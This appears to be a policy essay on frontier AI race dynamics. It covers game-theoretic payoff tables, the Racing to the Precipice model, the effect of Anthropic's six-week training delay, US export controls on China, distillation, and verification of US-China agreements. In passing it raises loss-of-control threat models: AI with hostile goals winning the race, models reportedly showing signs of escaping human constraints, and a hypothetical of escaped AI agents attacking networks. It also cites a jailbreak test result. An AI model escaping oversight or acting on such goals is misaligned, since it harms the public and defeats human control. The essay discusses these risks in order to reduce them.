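Bernard Williams gave a harder case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, but George objects to such research. The colleague answers that it will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, a man without such scruples will take the job and pursue the research more eagerly. By accepting, George would feed his family and slow the research a little.

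Someone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He thought that a morality that requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make this useful is an attack on his integrity. Glover is less sympathetic to this kind of objection. He admires people who can't bring themselves to take part in something terrible, but thinks that someone who refuses in order to stay morally pure may be making other people suffer for it.

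Refusing therefore makes less difference only to the extent that someone else would act about as soon, as effectively and with as much care. Even then, whoever acts is responsible for the act, just as a hired killer has committed murder even if another killer would have shot the victim anyway. Likewise, a developer whose model helps criminals shut down a hospital is responsible for releasing the model, even if a rival's would have worked just as well.

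George looks a lot like the careful developer who joins the race because others will run it anyway. But George does some good by working less eagerly than his replacement would. A frontier developer can't do good that way, because it has to work about as hard as its rivals to stay at the frontier.

### Three games

Whether a rival would carry on depends partly on what it gains by doing so. Game theorists set out such choices in payoff tables. Each table below shows one developer's payoffs, and the rival faces the same table from its own side. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

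In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is better for each developer whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 4 | 1 |

Both developers race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. Reassuring a developer that its rival will hold back doesn't help, because it would then get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. The payoffs have to change. A fine of 2 for racing would be enough, because racing would then bring 2 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if the rival races.

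An *assurance game* needs only one change, which is to swap the 3 and the 4:

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

Now each developer wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. So by holding back publicly, a developer can make its rivals confident enough to hold back too, even though nobody's interests have changed. Repeatedly saying that the race is unstoppable can have the opposite effect.

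Outsiders can't easily tell which of these games developers are in. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A company faces that pressure in both tables whenever it expects its rivals to race. The useful question for a chief executive is what the company would do if it were sure that the others had stopped.

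Katja Grace described a third possibility in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race somebody can get ahead and win, but in this one the winner may be advanced AI itself, with goals that conflict with ours. In that case rushing can be the losing move:

| The winner also loses | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | −5 |
| **We race** | −4 | −8 |

Grace compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully. In this situation, a developer should hold back even if its rival races, because a second racer makes disaster more likely for everyone.

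*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar point about countries. Countries in past arms races risked being overtaken and starting a war. The paper argues that an AI race adds the risk that humans lose control of their future to the systems they build, which would be a defeat for the leading country too.

The third table depends heavily on how much danger one more racer adds. If joining a race that is already under way made things only slightly worse, the −8 might be −4.5, which is better than the −5 for standing aside. "Someone else will do it anyway" would then be a good reason to join a race, though still a bad reason to start one. Grace lists other things that change the numbers: how much safety a developer gains by going slower, how far its safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others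 respond.

She also notes that a company's payoffs can differ from the public's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but Meta's researchers and investors may care a lot. A company could be in a prisoner's dilemma over profits while the public faces the payoffs in the third table.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The tables allow only two choices, but real developers can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. Each team has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*, so it falls from 100% with no safety to zero with full safety.

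A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with zero enmity is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by going below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team stays behind if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose and stay ahead is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, with a lead of 0.2 and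 full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.25, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

This gives a direct way to test whether one developer's withdrawal matters. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, at full enmity:

- If nobody withdraws, the leader is 0.2 ahead and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.
- If the last team withdraws, nothing changes.
- If the middle team withdraws, the leader's margin grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50 per cent.
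- If the leader withdraws, the middle team leads by 0.3 and the chance falls to 70 per cent.

So a company can be right that its own withdrawal would achieve nothing, even if withdrawal by the company just ahead of it would help. But the leader's exit can also make disaster more likely. If the last team had a capability of 0.6, the middle team would be only 0.1 ahead of it, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent if the leader left.

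In the paper, enmity between teams raises the danger, extra teams often do too, and both matter more when cutting safety counts for more than skill. The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger. If two teams at full enmity have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and neither knows even its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know their own capabilities, or everybody's, it rises to about 67 per cent on average. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind risks losing its lead if it is too cautious. With five teams that don't know any capabilities, the chance is 80 per cent.

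The result about information is limited because the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use what they know about each other only to race better. Real developers who wanted to agree on a slowdown would need some of the same knowledge to check that the others were keeping to it. The model also assumes that teams in the same position would be equally careful, which developers like Anthropic deny.

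### A calculation with a third option

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argued that a careful developer has reason to keep building. If you think AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when you build it quickly, and about 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This is correct, but it compares only building quickly and stopping alone.

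In an invented example, a careful developer can carry on, leave the race, or carry on while offering to slow down if its rivals will. If it carries on, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it finishes first and 20 per cent if a rival does. The offer has no downside and a 20 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, everyone has more time and the risk falls to 8 per cent.

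| The careful developer's choice | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| Leaves | Rivals as careful as before | 20% |
| Carries on and offers to slow together | 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 12.5% | 11.6% |

Leaving is the worst choice unless it makes the rivals much safer. Their risk would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 12.5 per cent, which could happen if the developer's presence had been rushing them and they used the extra time well.

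The offer is the best choice, even though it will probably fail. A developer that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed won't see this, because it has in effect set the offer's chance of success at zero. The third row then gives 12.5 per cent, the same as carrying on, so the offer seems pointless. The developer compares only 12.5 per cent with 20 and concludes that it should race. That comparison is correct, but it leaves out the better option, which the developer ruled out by assuming that its rivals wouldn't change.

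Rivals may not believe a developer that only offers to slow down, so it might have to delay first to show that it means it. If they then refuse, it has lost time. If the delay lowers its chance of finishing first from 50 to 45 per cent, the risk after a refusal is 13.25 per cent. The overall risk, counting both acceptance and refusal, is 12.2 per cent, still slightly better than carrying on. If its chance falls to 40 per cent, the risk after a refusal is 14 per cent and the overall risk is 12.8 per cent, so the offer is a mistake. The break-even point is a 42.5 per cent chance of finishing first.

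But an offer that sets the developer back may also be more convincing. A developer whose chance falls to 40 per cent should still make the offer if it raises the probability of success above 25 per cent. The argument is then about how far a delay would set the developer back and how likely rivals are to respond, and a developer can look for evidence on both.

Even the best option in the example has more than a one in nine chance of catastrophe, so a government that could lower the risk further would have good reason not to leave the choice to the developer.

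### How quickly followers catch up

The closer a developer's rivals are, the less time its restraint can gain and the more ground it can lose if its offer fails. *Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are a useful measure of how close rivals are because no company can take them back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days such models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, had a lag of 93 days, while the figure for Amazon Ergo was 177.

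Other measures give a similar gap. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported an average lag of about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, was 4.4 months. At that lag, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla found that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

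In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading developer that lost six weeks would use up almost half of a 93-day lead.

These figures support the claim that one company can't keep a capability to itself for long. They are weaker evidence that AI would advance just as fast without that company. A follower's lag is the time it takes to match something another company has already done. The follower knows the goal is reachable, has often seen the product, and may have trained its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). If the leader stopped, followers would lose that help once they caught up, and might then advance more slowly. A three-month lag therefore doesn't mean that the leader's exit would delay later advances by only three months.

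### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's recent delay is a chance to estimate what one developer achieves by holding back. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. When Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, few outsiders knew. This time Amodei announced the delay himself, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported it the same day.

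The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI development to estimate the effect. The model centers on *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. The group estimates how much effective compute developers need before AI can take over their coding, and later their research.

The coding milestone is the point at which AI coding is so good that a company would rather lose its human engineers than lose the AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group prefers to forecast this milestone from how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They take the gain above normal speed, estimate how often it doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the milestone. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI have a gain of 0.5. After one doubling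 the gain is 1 and they work twice as fast, and after another the gain is 2 and they work three times as fast.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the world's best human research team working without AI. They published the forecast quickly because they thought it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

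In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, assuming Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but each week of delay still postpones those capabilities by less than half a day.

Part of the reason may be that pretraining isn't currently what limits progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a limit on how good pretrained models may become. They find it plausible that a company could already reach a superhuman AI researcher by applying *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model to use its abilities, to existing pretrained models. Researchers also keep finding better methods while they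 wait. These unused methods accumulate into what Larsen et al. call an *overhang*, which a company can apply all at once when it resumes. Someone can also leak or steal the methods before then. Larsen et al. still think a temporary limit can be worthwhile, because the extra time may matter more than the faster progress afterwards.

A different kind of restraint has a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period when AI was automating research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would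 delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one also arrives later, and the delays add up. The total delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

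All these figures come from one model, so Gould and Bostock's results don't independently support Lifland's. The group's estimates are also medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. But even if the estimates are inexact, a six-week delay to one stage of training delays AI as a whole by less than six weeks, and someone who hears only the headline will probably overestimate the delay.

The estimate also covers only dates, while Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it could reduce the risk considerably without postponing anything. A longer postponement wouldn't have helped much if the company achieves little in those six weeks.

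The estimate also leaves out any effect on rivals. A competitor might use the six weeks to get ahead, or might feel freer to delay its own training. If every developer copied this delay, each would presumably lose only a few days too. Anthropic's delay would matter more if it led others to adopt longer waiting periods or made a joint slowdown more likely. In the invented example, even an offer with a serious downside was worth making if it improved the odds of agreement enough.

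Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the safety practices Anthropic spreads by leading are far too weak to make up for the racing it encourages. If he is right, Anthropic would do more good by slowing down enough to stop setting the pace than by pausing briefly and then resuming its old speed.

A delay also reassures rivals only if they believe it is real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that the announcement was so public that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. Outside evaluators with access to the training schedule could settle the question more reliably. Until someone does, a competitor can't tell whether Anthropic gave up six weeks of its lead or presented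 its normal schedule as a delay.

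## Chinese rivals and computing power

Even if every American developer copied Anthropic's delay, Chinese developers could carry on. Scott Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, and added that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. He was predicting what China would do and judging how bad it would be to fall behind. Computing power bears on both because it limits how fast Chinese companies can catch up, and the American government partly controls how much of it they get.

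### Why a lasting lead might matter

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, gives several reasons for wanting a lead over China in AI. Dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do that work instead. A government could also put a new military capability into use within weeks. Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. AI also speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could extend to other technologies.

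Anthropic also argues that a close race would put more pressure on companies in both countries to cut safety work, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that Chinese companies are less careful about safety. As of 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common jailbreak on a DeepSeek model, it complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

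That is a large difference, and it matters more because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. But the test measures whether a model helps criminals, so it is weak evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a much more capable system. Anthropic would also profit from rules that held back Chinese competitors, so its account of them needs checking against other evidence.

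### Why racing could fail even if the fears are justified

The most direct reply to Bessent comes from two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. By their definition, a country races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. It then avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They think the case for racing usually depends on four assumptions:

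1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

They first accept all four and argue that racing is still a bad bet. AI that pursues its own goals is only one of the dangers. The people who control an obedient AI could misuse it, a country about to lose the race could start a war to prevent that, and people could gradually give AI systems so much power that they couldn't take it back. Alignment research mainly addresses the first danger, so a country could win the race with an obedient AI and still suffer a missile attack from the loser.

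Some of these dangers call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to develop however fast the technology moves. One such danger is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find submarines and missiles, or if governments believed that it did, they would have reason to keep their weapons ready to launch at shorter notice. Diplomats would have less time to deal with this in a race to develop AI.

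Supporters of racing often reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. A test that finds a dangerous model is also of little use to a country that has decided stopping is too risky.

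They then question the second assumption. A country whose AI was at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A big lead is also hard to keep, because competitors can steal the weights, copy the model's behaviour or sabotage the data centre. They rate AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states.

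They express the argument as payoffs for one country, where higher is better and only the order of the numbers matters:

| | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in that row racing is still never worse than restraint and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint becomes the better choice only if racing alone is worth slightly less than 3, or if the risk of extinction makes a race between both countries worse than losing to the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum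 mention the second possibility in a footnote but don't include it in the numbers.

Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's, because racing convinces a rival that it must race too. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no country is ever in that position. Bessent's prediction implies that America is in that position.

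### Whether China is racing for the same thing

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support in any of them for the view that China was racing to AGI. They add their own reasons for doubting that anyone was in such a race: governments were spending little on the most advanced models, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had open weights.

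Some of this evidence is out of date. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private. That could be a sign of national rivalry, but companies that want paying customers would do the same. Anthropic also notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems. However, it describes China's "AI+" programme as a plan to spread AI through the economy and the state. The Chinese government clearly wants to be strong in AI, but that doesn't mean it has a crash programme to build AGI first.

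There is also newer evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An American negotiator would not have to start by persuading the party that the danger is worth discussing. However, the essay does not set policy, and Chinese leaders may fear the technology and still want to build it first, as the American companies do.

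None of this shows that China would stop if America did. Bessent's argument doesn't require China to be racing, because a company that kept selling better models would eventually overtake competitors that had stopped. The evidence from 2025 suggests that China was not racing towards AGI, which makes the problem less urgent but doesn't remove it. Bessent was also talking about America pausing alone, so his remark isn't evidence of how China would respond to a serious offer to pause together.

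### What developers think policy can change

Developers who say China won't stop also ask the American government to slow it down. In one paper, Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It therefore treats China's ambition as given, but China's progress as partly dependent on American choices.

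| Factor | How Anthropic's paper treats it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | Movable, through enforcement | American and allied governments, chip sellers |
| American chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Movable, through new rules | The US government, host countries, data centre owners |
| Machines for making chips, and their maintenance | Movable, through tighter controls | American and allied governments |
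| Copying of American models | Movable, through law and detection | Congress, American developers |
| China's talent, energy and data | Given | Mainly China |
| The Chinese government's wish to lead | Given | Chinese leaders, perhaps in response to others |
| The speed of American AI development | An acceleration that makes action urgent | American developers and their government |

The two claims are consistent, because China could be slowed even if it can't be stopped. Amodei took this position in January, when he called stopping AI untenable but thought that denying China chips could give democracies a few years. But this position supports a much weaker conclusion than "we can't pause".

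If export controls can produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, American developers could slow down for some of that time without falling behind, so China's progress would limit the length of a pause but not rule one out. The lead would be about as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and nobody is using part of it to slow down. Amodei's September proposal fits the argument better, because he would use part of the lead to improve safety.

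Anthropic's explanation of how Chinese companies stay close also weakens Bessent's case. Anthropic says they rely on American chips and on the outputs of American models. If that is right, a pause would slow them too once they had caught up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers are six months ahead and stop for a year. Chinese companies take six months to reach the same point, then move at a third of their old speed for the remaining six months. They end the year two months ahead, rather than the six months they would have led by at their old speed.

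The effect on negotiations is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. A weaker party may have more reason to bargain, but it may refuse any agreement that would keep it in second place, and the stronger party may see little need to offer a deal. If both sides believe that the leader could soon dominate the world, a large lead could also provoke the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

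### How the chip controls work

Under US export controls, a company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, which can refuse. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going.

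The US government loosened and tightened these controls within a single year. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have a third party test the chips there, and check who would use them, including remotely.

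As Anthropic complained in May, the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the government considers diversion more likely there.

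No AI company can impose export controls, though it can lobby for them and screen its own customers. The United States can't impose all of them alone either, because chipmakers need machines and parts from several allied countries. These include *extreme ultraviolet* machines, which print the finest circuits and which China can't obtain. A developer therefore can't control China's computing power on its own, but a group of governments can limit it.

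### What the controls have achieved

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chip output will provide only 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories blame American export controls for a shortage of computing power, which they name as one of their main constraints. The executives have little reason to make American policy look effective, although they might exaggerate the problem to get the controls lifted.

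It is less clear how much the shortage slows their models. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December, not the years one might expect when the country's leading chipmaker produces a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia. Anthropic thinks evasion and copying mostly explain why the gap is so small. Chinese researchers may also have become better at using fewer chips, in which case tighter rules would add less to the American lead than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic replies that companies find efficient methods by running many experiments, which also takes chips.

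There is good evidence of evasion, though the amount is uncertain. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Tang reports that the American authorities suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips there too. Some of the evasion involves no smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have bought advanced chips without the licences that older rules still required, after the US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of licensing rules.

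The November rule partly tests these explanations. If the rented chips were important and the rule works, Chinese companies should fall further behind during 2027. If they keep pace even though inspectors find little evasion, the controls probably matter less than Anthropic thinks. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right if the companies find another way to get chips.

Export controls might also push China to make its own chips sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing began investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls and still has not caught up. Bessent made a similar point in a November interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. If China declines even chips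 it is allowed to buy, it seems to want independence whether or not America tightens the rules. The controls would then give America influence only until Chinese factories caught up.

### Copying a model from its answers

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers commonly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. The developer never sees that model's weights, but it gets worked examples of abilities that the competitor paid a great deal to develop.

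Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. It quotes Chinese state-owned media describing distillation as the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher calling it a shortcut. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show how far behind Chinese models would be without it, and Anthropic gives no separate estimate.

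American developers have more control over this copying than they do over chips. They can verify customers, look for accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions, and share what they find. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal, though a law would be hard to enforce against a company in China. Any defence is limited because a competitor can train on any answer that a customer can read. A developer could prevent most of the copying by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue. So when a company points to how quickly competitors catch up, its own decision to sell the model is part of the explanation.

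Controls on chips could also reduce distillation, because a company needs computing power to train on the answers it has collected. But distillation makes the controls less effective by letting a company achieve more with the chips it has.

### Developers' own demand for computing power

AI developers and their suppliers are buying the computing power whose growth developers often describe as a trend outside their control. According to Fortune, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware counted for 2025. Not all of this pays for AI, and much of the computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. But frontier developers are among the biggest users of these data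 centres, and their orders help justify building more.

A single company can cut its own spending, but others might then buy the chips it gave up. In the short run, while chip factories are at full capacity, this could leave total computing power unchanged and help less careful competitors. Over several years, lower demand from many companies would mean fewer chip factories and data centres. The big buyers together can therefore control how much computing power the world has, though a single developer largely cannot.

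Today's spending also makes it harder to slow down later. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. A company with such commitments needs revenue from its data centres whether or not its next model is safe. In 2029 its executives may truthfully say they can't afford to pause, partly because of contracts the company signed in 2026.

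Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in AI and expects tighter limits on China's supply to slow Chinese progress. Limits on the American supply would presumably slow American progress for the same reason. Limiting only the American supply would give up America's advantage, which Anthropic wants to keep. But if both countries accepted limits, their governments could use them to slow AI everywhere.

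### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In the same month that he said China wouldn't pause, Bessent discussed AI safety with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the talks produced a proposal for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments confirmed the plan in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which announce a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

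Such a hotline could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped and began attacking Chinese networks. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers block the agents. But the company would first have to notice the escape, and the US government would have to be willing to admit it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

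Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his speech. Shared tests would be useful in a wider agreement, since both countries must agree on how to recognise a dangerous model before either can promise to hold one back.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions came out. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that they also favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong rules that would suppress the technology. The two leaders are due to meet again in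 Miami in mid-December.

These agreements do not slow AI development, and Bessent still argues that American laboratories must keep their lead. The agreements are poor evidence that China would accept a pause, but they show that the two governments can agree on limited safety measures while competing over chips. They would have to do so repeatedly to reach anything more ambitious.

### What a wider agreement could check

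A promise to slow down is worth little to either government unless it can check that the other is keeping it, which is called *verification*. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, recommend turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. The group includes American, Chinese and European researchers, Ó hÉigeartaigh among them. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say these vary in maturity.

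Computing power is the most promising thing to check because it is physical. A large data centre needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so it is difficult to hide. Inspectors could count its chips, and equipment on site could record how heavily they were used. A cryptographic proof might let a developer show that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model. An agreement to limit the largest training runs would therefore be easier to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

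The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is much harder to verify. An outsider watching a missile launch can't see whether an officer considered the decision or merely approved what a computer recommended. The incident channel has a similar weakness, since a government that hears nothing can't tell whether the other side had no incident or chose not to report one.

Evasion of export controls would also make an agreement harder to verify. Smuggled chips don't appear in official records, so a country could use them for a secret project. The new requirement that foreign data centres identify their users should help fill some of the gaps, but China may not trust records that Washington designed to restrict it.

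Inspectors need to catch violations early enough for other countries to respond. If a country breaking an agreement needed eight months to build a dangerous model, and inspectors noticed within two, other countries would have at least six months to respond. Better algorithms would shorten that period by reducing the number of chips a secret project needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They think such threats could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but not permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

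Threats also become more dangerous when verification is poor. A government might fire missiles at a data centre if it wrongly believed the centre was close to producing superintelligence and cyberattacks had failed to stop the work. Reliable inspections would make that mistake less likely, so even countries that expect to remain rivals have a reason to allow them.

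## Regulation as a given and as something developers influence

The US government can bind every American developer to the same rules without China's cooperation, which it would need to inspect a Chinese data centre. A strong enough law would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, because careful American companies would no longer lose ground to careless ones at home. Holden Karnofsky didn't expect such a law when he defended dropping the promise in February 2026, and Williams and Freund quote his view that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". But developers spend millions of dollars a year trying to influence the law, so his forecast was partly about the results of their own efforts.

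### The dispute over political will

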